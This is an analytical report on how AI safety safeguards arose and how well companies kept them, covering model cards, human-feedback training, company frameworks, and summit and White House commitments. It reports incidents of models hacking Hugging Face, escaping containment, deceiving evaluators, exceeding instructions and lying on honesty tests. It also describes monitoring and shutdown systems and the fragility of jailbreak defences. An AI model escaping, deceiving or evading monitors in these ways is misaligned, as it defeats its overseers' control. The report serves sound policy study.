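Some ideas spread among engineers long before legislators noticed them. In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues presented *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which introduced model cards. They wanted each card to report results separately for different groups, because a good average score could hide failures. A smile detector, for example, might work well overall but badly for older men.

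"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) was written mostly by Google employees, so the idea of model cards came from a company rather than a university. OpenAI wrote a card for GPT-2 the same year. In 2023 Anthropic promised cards for its significant new models, and California's SB 53 later made a similar report compulsory for frontier models. The main concern shifted from unfair treatment in the 2019 paper to catastrophe in SB 53.

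Training on human feedback also started in companies. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the key experiment in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot's controller then trained to earn high scores from that model. Less than an hour of human judgments taught the robot to backflip, a task that would have been hard to specify in code.

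In 2022 OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same approach, and developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. The training made the product better as well as safer, so developers didn't need a law to make them adopt it.

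Researchers then showed that these refusals were fragile. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky cites work showing that certain patterns of dialogue could get models to help with nearly any task, and that people with a model's weights could cheaply remove its refusals. These findings strengthened the case for separate filters and for protecting the weights.

Outside organizations also strengthened the case for external red-teaming. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023, and that July the leading companies promised the White House they would have their models tested in this way. Anthropic went further in its policy two months later, promising not to release its next class of models if expert attackers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

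RAND, an American think tank, was the main source of ideas for protecting model weights. Its report defined five levels of security by the attackers each could stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Painter calls the report very influential on company policies, and Karnofsky found it prominent in both Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's. The report also gave companies a respectable reason not to aim for the top level, which RAND judged impossible for now.

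The clearest case of a university forcing a change concerns training data. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found pornography and racist material in a dataset from the German nonprofit LAION. LAION still released a larger dataset, LAION-5B, in 2022. It is a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

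In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the image dataset LAION-5B. Thiel used the dataset's safety scores to pick out likely abuse images, then used software to compare them with digital fingerprints of known ones. Canadian child protection specialists helped confirm the matches, so the researchers did not have to look at the pictures. LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 released a version with 2,236 suspect links removed.

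The British government had included audits of training data in a list of recommendations two months before Thiel's report. Thiel, by contrast, reported a specific finding about a named dataset, which LAION could hardly ignore. The cleanup did not affect old copies of the dataset or models already trained on it.

Under the coding rule, the main safeguards in this section come out as follows.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
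|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks with capability thresholds | Originator: ARC Evals. Adopters: Anthropic, other developers, California, the EU. Implementers: developers. Enforcers: California's attorney general, the European Commission | Enforceable duty | Catastrophic | In force |
| Model cards and similar reports | Originators: Mitchell and colleagues. Adopters: developers, California. Implementers: developers. Enforcer: California's attorney general | Enforceable duty | Both | In force |
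| Training on human feedback | Originators: researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Adopters and implementers: developers | Working control | Both | In force |
| Voluntary outside red-teaming | Originator: unknown. Adopters: developers. Implementers: developers and outside testers | Internal procedure | Both | In force |
| Cleaning of LAION-5B | Originator and trigger: Stanford Internet Observatory. Adopter and implementer: LAION | Working control | Present | In force |

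### Ideas that went nowhere

Looking only at adopted ideas would overstate researchers' influence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. More than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). No leading developer paused, and no government required one to.

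Licensing frontier models had more powerful supporters, but Congress never created an agency to do it. Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring developers to get a license, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023.

SB 294 put several ideas into one proposal, so comparing it with SB 53 shows which ones lawmakers kept. SB 53 included the publication of safety plans. It left out new liability for companies that failed to take precautions and the requirement for cloud firms to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a frontier model.

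### Whether companies chose the mild ideas

One criticism is that companies accepted the ideas that required the least of them. ARC Evals designed its proposal to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Painter explains that skeptics had no reason to object because the policy would require nothing of them if dangerous capabilities were far away. A company could therefore sign up in 2023 and leave the more demanding measures for later.

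In February 2026, as a possible pause came closer, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Karnofsky, who had joined the company in January 2025, led the rewrite of the policy. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, but the 2023 ARC Evals page listed readiness to pause as a key component of a good policy. In his defense, the same page suggested an escape clause for developers who believed their rivals were more dangerous. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

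The fate of SB 1047 also supports the critics. Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office, which also said that the bill's precautions were in line with the industry's best practices. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, apparently because they preferred safety plans that did not expose them to lawsuits.

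A mild policy can still change what a company does. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its scaling policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder for them to refuse. Painter has seen companies with such policies put more people and money into security. However, both are judging a project they helped create. Anthropic's filter is more convincing evidence because it sometimes blocks legitimate questions from paying customers, which a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to accept.

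### Money, jobs and independence

The people who propose safeguards often have ties to the companies that would have to adopt them. While promoting scaling policies in 2023, Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Clark left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. One contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI.

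The Carnegie report of November 2026 is unusually open about such moves. Its notes list where several contributors went after finishing their work:

| Contributor | Role in the report | Now at |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Writer | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | Adviser | OpenAI |
| Stephen Clare | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
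| Michael Chen | Writer | California Office of Emergency Services |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety research. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Cuéllar's move stands out most because he co-led the California report, and Anthropic is one of the companies the resulting law regulates.

A later job doesn't show that someone's earlier advice was biased. The greater worry is that people who may want to work for a company or funder will avoid proposing anything it would strongly oppose, and a disclosure note can't reveal proposals they never made. People also move in other directions, and an agency that has to interpret incident reports benefits from hiring someone who has studied them.

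Expertise is also scarce. Christiano worked on human feedback, founded the center behind ARC Evals, advised Anthropic and publicly supported Wiener's bill. He also sat on the panel that reviewed the UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Excluding everyone with such connections would have left governments with few people who had tested a frontier model. Britain mixed them with others on its panel, including Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is skeptical of many claims about what AI can do.

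These groups do criticize the companies. Painter used OpenAI's biological weapons tests to show how a company can publish many results without establishing that a model lacks a given capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, complain that the company will be "grading its own homework", and that dropping the pause makes it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Both work at GovAI, a research institute in the same small circle, and Williams also helped write the Carnegie report. They were fairly positive about the new policy overall, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They criticize how well a company carries out its framework, and assume that companies will write their own.

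## What companies put into practice on their own

By 2026 the leading American developers had turned METR's idea into written policies. A frontier safety framework specifies how to test what a model can do, the threshold above which the model needs protections, what those protections are, and who decides whether they are good enough.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

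OpenAI first used the Critical rating in 2026, for a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that staff decided on August 7 that Astra might qualify, so they monitored every use of the model with tools. After more tests, OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had met the threshold. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

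These policies can fail if the tests are weak, because a model that underperforms stays below the threshold and triggers no further measures. METR lists "full capability elicitation", a serious effort to get the model's best performance, as a common element of these policies. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

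Some thresholds are also hard to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI that automates AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Neither condition has a standard test. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had needed more subjective judgment than it would like to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 met an earlier version of this threshold.

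The table compares one rule from each of five frameworks. It gives the Google DeepMind and xAI rules as Gallagher reports them in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The grades, and most of the criticisms in the third column, come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | A rule in its framework | Decisions and oversight | Framework grade, July 2026 |
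|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep strong protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | A company trust approves the choice of outside reviewers | B- |
| OpenAI | Protect a Critical model during development as well as after release | Leadership can overrule the safety advisers | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Test again after a "material increase in performance" | Unclear who besides top executives can halt a release | C |
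| Meta | Address loss of control, though without measurable thresholds | No mechanism for auditing the framework | C- |
| xAI | Don't deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a set test | No procedure links a breached threshold to the release decision | D |

A safety framework is an internal procedure, and publishing one takes little effort. It becomes a working control only when engineers build the protections it calls for. The sacrifices a company made for safety are better evidence than a published framework of how seriously it takes the risk.

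### Decisions that cost something

In February 2019, years before anyone had written a safety framework, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

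OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 because it predicted misuse, not in response to an incident. The delay cost OpenAI little money, since GPT-2 wasn't a commercial product, but it annoyed researchers who suspected a publicity stunt and couldn't check the results. Two Brown University graduates built a replica by August 2019 with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which showed that withholding a model limits access only until others can copy it.

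Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was a much larger undertaking. It consists of a deployment standard, which covers misuse by customers, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model weights. The bioweapons filter belongs to the deployment standard. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic described four layers:

1. Access controls decide which customers get the normal protections and which vetted ones get exemptions.
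2. The real-time filters can interrupt an answer partway through.
3. Slower monitoring checks conversations afterward. A cheap model scans for anything suspicious and passes it to a stronger one.
4. A response team fixes newly discovered jailbreaks and retrains the filters on them.

For security, the plans required more than one person to approve access to the weights, limited staff computers to approved software, and included fake weights as bait for intruders.

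Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model had reached the bioweapons threshold. No attack had taken place. The protections include filters, which use computing power and block some legitimate questions, and a security standard. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic made that standard easier to meet by amending its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have corrected an unrealistic promise, but the timing looks bad. The protections have remained in place, and Anthropic promises in its July 2026 policy to keep them at least as strong.

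In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 per run. Again, the company acted because of what it saw in its own model, before any known attack. It gave up the revenue from selling its best model to everyone, but only until June, when it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

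OpenAI paused some of its training after its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. It immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restored them case by case. It then paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited both the hack and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons for the pauses.

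OpenAI says the new security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The work includes a monitoring system whose detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the run. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

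The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

The new system soon failed. On September 20, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That was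 five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced a month earlier.

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. It also abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a replacement in a new run. It resumed training on October 1 without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a run's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

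On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The decision delayed a major release by only weeks, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

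OpenAI's two pauses followed escapes, while the other four decisions followed forecasts or test results. Companies examine a model most closely just before releasing it, so that is when they tend to catch problems early. They were less careful with models still in the laboratory. Before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest and missed some others in which models used tools.

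In the coding table, "ended" means that a temporary measure finished without the company abandoning a promise.

| Safeguard | Roles | Highest level | Harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | Originator, adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Working control | Present | Ended |
| ASL-3 protections | Originators: ARC Evals, Anthropic. Trigger: Anthropic's test results. Adopter and implementer: Anthropic | Working control | Catastrophic | In force |
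| Limited access to Mythos Preview | Trigger: the model's hacking ability. Adopter and implementer: Anthropic | Working control | Catastrophic | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Triggers: the Hugging Face hack, Astra's possible Critical rating, the September escape. Adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Working control | Catastrophic | Ended |
| Monitoring and offline training at OpenAI | Triggers: the same incidents. Adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Working control | Catastrophic | In force |
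| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Trigger: alignment tests. Adopter and implementer: OpenAI | Working control | Catastrophic | In force |

### How outsiders scored the companies

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover whether a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and has a sound way of making decisions. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

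A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Some company had already adopted each of those practices, which weakens the argument that better frameworks are impractical. The gap was widest in decision-making, where the combined best practices would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

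All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them, or said only that they "may consider" pausing development. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. Protections against loss of control were mostly research plans, a weakness that looks worse after the events of July and September 2026.

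These percentages measure what companies' documents say, and a company can ignore a good policy or do careful work that its policy doesn't mention. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. They suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI also helped write the standard it was grading against, since Siméon Campos co-wrote the study and is the lead author of the risk management scheme behind its criteria.

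The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' behavior as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept individual ones confidential. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence.

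The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and some of its indicators reflect that. Companies earn points on one indicator for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organized, and on another for answering its survey. The index also grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so the two rankings aren't really independent. Its evidence ends before OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's grade reflects neither the escapes nor the company's response.

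### Three disputed cases

Whether companies follow their frameworks is a separate matter, and Gallagher describes three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which they may not have.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied to critics that the wording was ambiguous, and that the misalignment safeguards were meant only for models that could also act alone over long periods. Under that reading, the requirement depended on an ability that OpenAI admitted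 it had no robust way to test for. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous.

It is less clear whether Google kept its commitment. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further tests had shown it to be safe for release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update, this time with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is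 plausible but unproven. Google may well have done the tests it promised, but outsiders couldn't tell because it hadn't published them.

xAI committed the clearest breach of a company's own safety rules. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly say false things under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This defense is weak because a coding agent that lies about its work can cause more trouble than a chatbot that lies in conversation. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

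xAI's rule was the easiest of the three to catch a company breaking because it contained a number. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to write vague rules.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic could double the deadline only because it sets its own rules.

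### Whether companies should write their own rules

The best argument for relying on companies is that nobody else could have taken most of these measures. Only OpenAI was in a position to detect that its research model was contacting an outside chatbot and to stop the run. Anthropic had the weights, engineers and customer traffic it needed to build and tune a filter. Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI extended its monitoring of Astra once it suspected the model was Critical, while a legislature would have needed months to hold a hearing.

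Companies have also acted against their commercial interests without waiting for competitors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. OpenAI then paused some of its training in August while its rivals continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by saying its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. By late September, Anthropic had admitted that its agents, too, had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations.

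Gallagher argues that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules", because a company that slows down falls behind one that doesn't. Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy supports this. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown, but did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of Gallagher's claim, but they lasted about two weeks each and followed embarrassing failures. They are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for months over a risk that only its own staff could see.

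Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but worries that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The people who shelved the model could have released it instead. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership overrule the safety advisers, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power.

Financial accounting separates these jobs. In the United States, a nonprofit board of experts writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and companies have to follow the standards. Gallagher wants something similar for AI, and points out that auditors alone wouldn't be enough, since a company can easily pass an audit against a weak standard it wrote itself. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the standards. That is a good reason to keep legislators from specifying how a filter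 should work, but a much weaker reason to let a developer decide whether its own filter is good enough.

Companies also lack some of the relevant skills. OpenAI's staff missed security holes that remained after the company had tightened its security and resumed training. On October 22, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

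## What companies promised governments, and what they delivered

A government that can't or won't pass a law can still ask companies for a promise. A president or prime minister invites the leading developers to a meeting, and officials and companies agree on a text. Any company can walk away, so the promises can't go much further than the most reluctant signatory will accept. The publicity then makes it awkward for a large developer to refuse. Governments have mostly left academics and watchdog groups to check whether companies keep their promises, and these groups see only what the companies publish.

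### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

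The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company could therefore have released a model just short of the industry's best without having to test its safety. The September text mostly closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

Wang and colleagues turned phrases from the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

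The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
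| Red-team models, including with outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |

The top score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. On model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average for this commitment is 17 percent in the study's abstract but 23 percent elsewhere in the study, because Palantir has full marks in one table and zero in the text.

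A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, so the company may have kept it without telling anyone. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

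The study can't show that the promises caused any of this conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. The results on individual indicators are consistent with that explanation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to do anyway to sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with it.

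The researchers recommended that future promises be specific, suit each signatory's business and come with a public progress report, perhaps after six months. They praised a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

These scores are two years old and predate both SB 53 and the escapes of 2026. Later scorecards have mostly measured a different promise, which companies made in Seoul.

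### Bletchley and Seoul

The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, mainly produced a declaration in which governments agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies for them. Companies published their safety policies beforehand, as the British government had asked.

At the second summit, in May 2024, companies signed their own text. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would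 explain which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it couldn't, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The announcement included approving quotes from 13 of the 16 signatories. Four of those 13 (IBM, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had still not published a full framework 19 months later.

The Midas Project (2025) graded the companies after the February 10, 2025, deadline and found that ten of the 16 had not fully kept the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. xAI did not publish the framework described earlier until August, six months late.

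By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not published anything: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a policy.

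Some of the published frameworks leave out parts of what the companies promised in Seoul. The promised contents included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for not releasing a model, and conditions for not developing it further. Going by METR's breakdown, six of the twelve frameworks had all three.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Would halt release | Would halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
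| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Nineteen months after the Seoul summit, six of the original 16 signatories had a framework with the main things they had promised. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed at the summit.

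The median score of 18 percent from Stelling and colleagues suggests that the frameworks' quality was also low. They found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to a company's own staff than to outsiders trying to hold it to account.

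It is even harder to establish whether companies follow the documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders check, and names Anthropic and G42 as companies that had already promised to commission such reviews.

The latest measurement, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, but described them as having "weak teeth".

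### Paris and New Delhi

Governments also promised at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals ready to discuss before the Paris summit, according to the UK government. But France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and devoted it largely to investment, with President Macron announcing €109 billion for AI in France.

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies had been due to bring their new safety frameworks, and participating organizations hastily arranged for them to present these in hotels around the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that the summit entirely ignored the promises made in Seoul. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called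 the summit a "missed opportunity" and that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration.

The Paris summit was the natural occasion to embarrass the companies that had published nothing, but the hosts did not use it. Summits keep pressure on companies only if each host cares about the previous host's agenda. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates to February 19–20, 2026. Any pledges companies made there came a year after the Seoul deadline.

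### Whether summits create safeguards

Skeptics say that summits record what the leading companies already do, and the Seoul text supports them. It drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. In the official announcement, companies were asked to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI's representative used the occasion to mention the one the company had adopted the year before. For these three companies, the summit probably added almost nothing beyond what they would have done anyway.

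The promise probably had a larger effect on companies that had not yet published frameworks. Nine more published them between the summit and December 2025, and all nine had signed the promise. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might have copied their rivals eventually, but a public deadline gave their safety staff something to cite when arguing for a framework. Naver, a South Korean internet company, probably would not have written a document about losing control of AI in this period if its own government had not been co-hosting the summit.

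The comparison does not isolate the effect of signing at Seoul, because companies that intended to write a framework were more likely to sign, and by 2025 the EU's rules and SB 53 were also pushing companies to write one. Some companies signed and then published nothing, which shows how weak the pressure from Seoul was. Seoul probably spread an existing practice to more companies, but in a less substantial form. The improvements of 2026 came as legal deadlines approached, so the laws are a more likely cause of those than Seoul.

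### The White House accord of 2026

The White House returned to voluntary promises after a summer in which companies repeatedly disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to systems. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four such cases, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed earlier commitments in both 2023 and 2024, are not among the signatories.

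Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers:

1. Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
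3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

This is a sensible design, and banks have long used something similar. Most of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined had no internal audit, a weakness that the layers address. But the accord creates no legal requirement. It says only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

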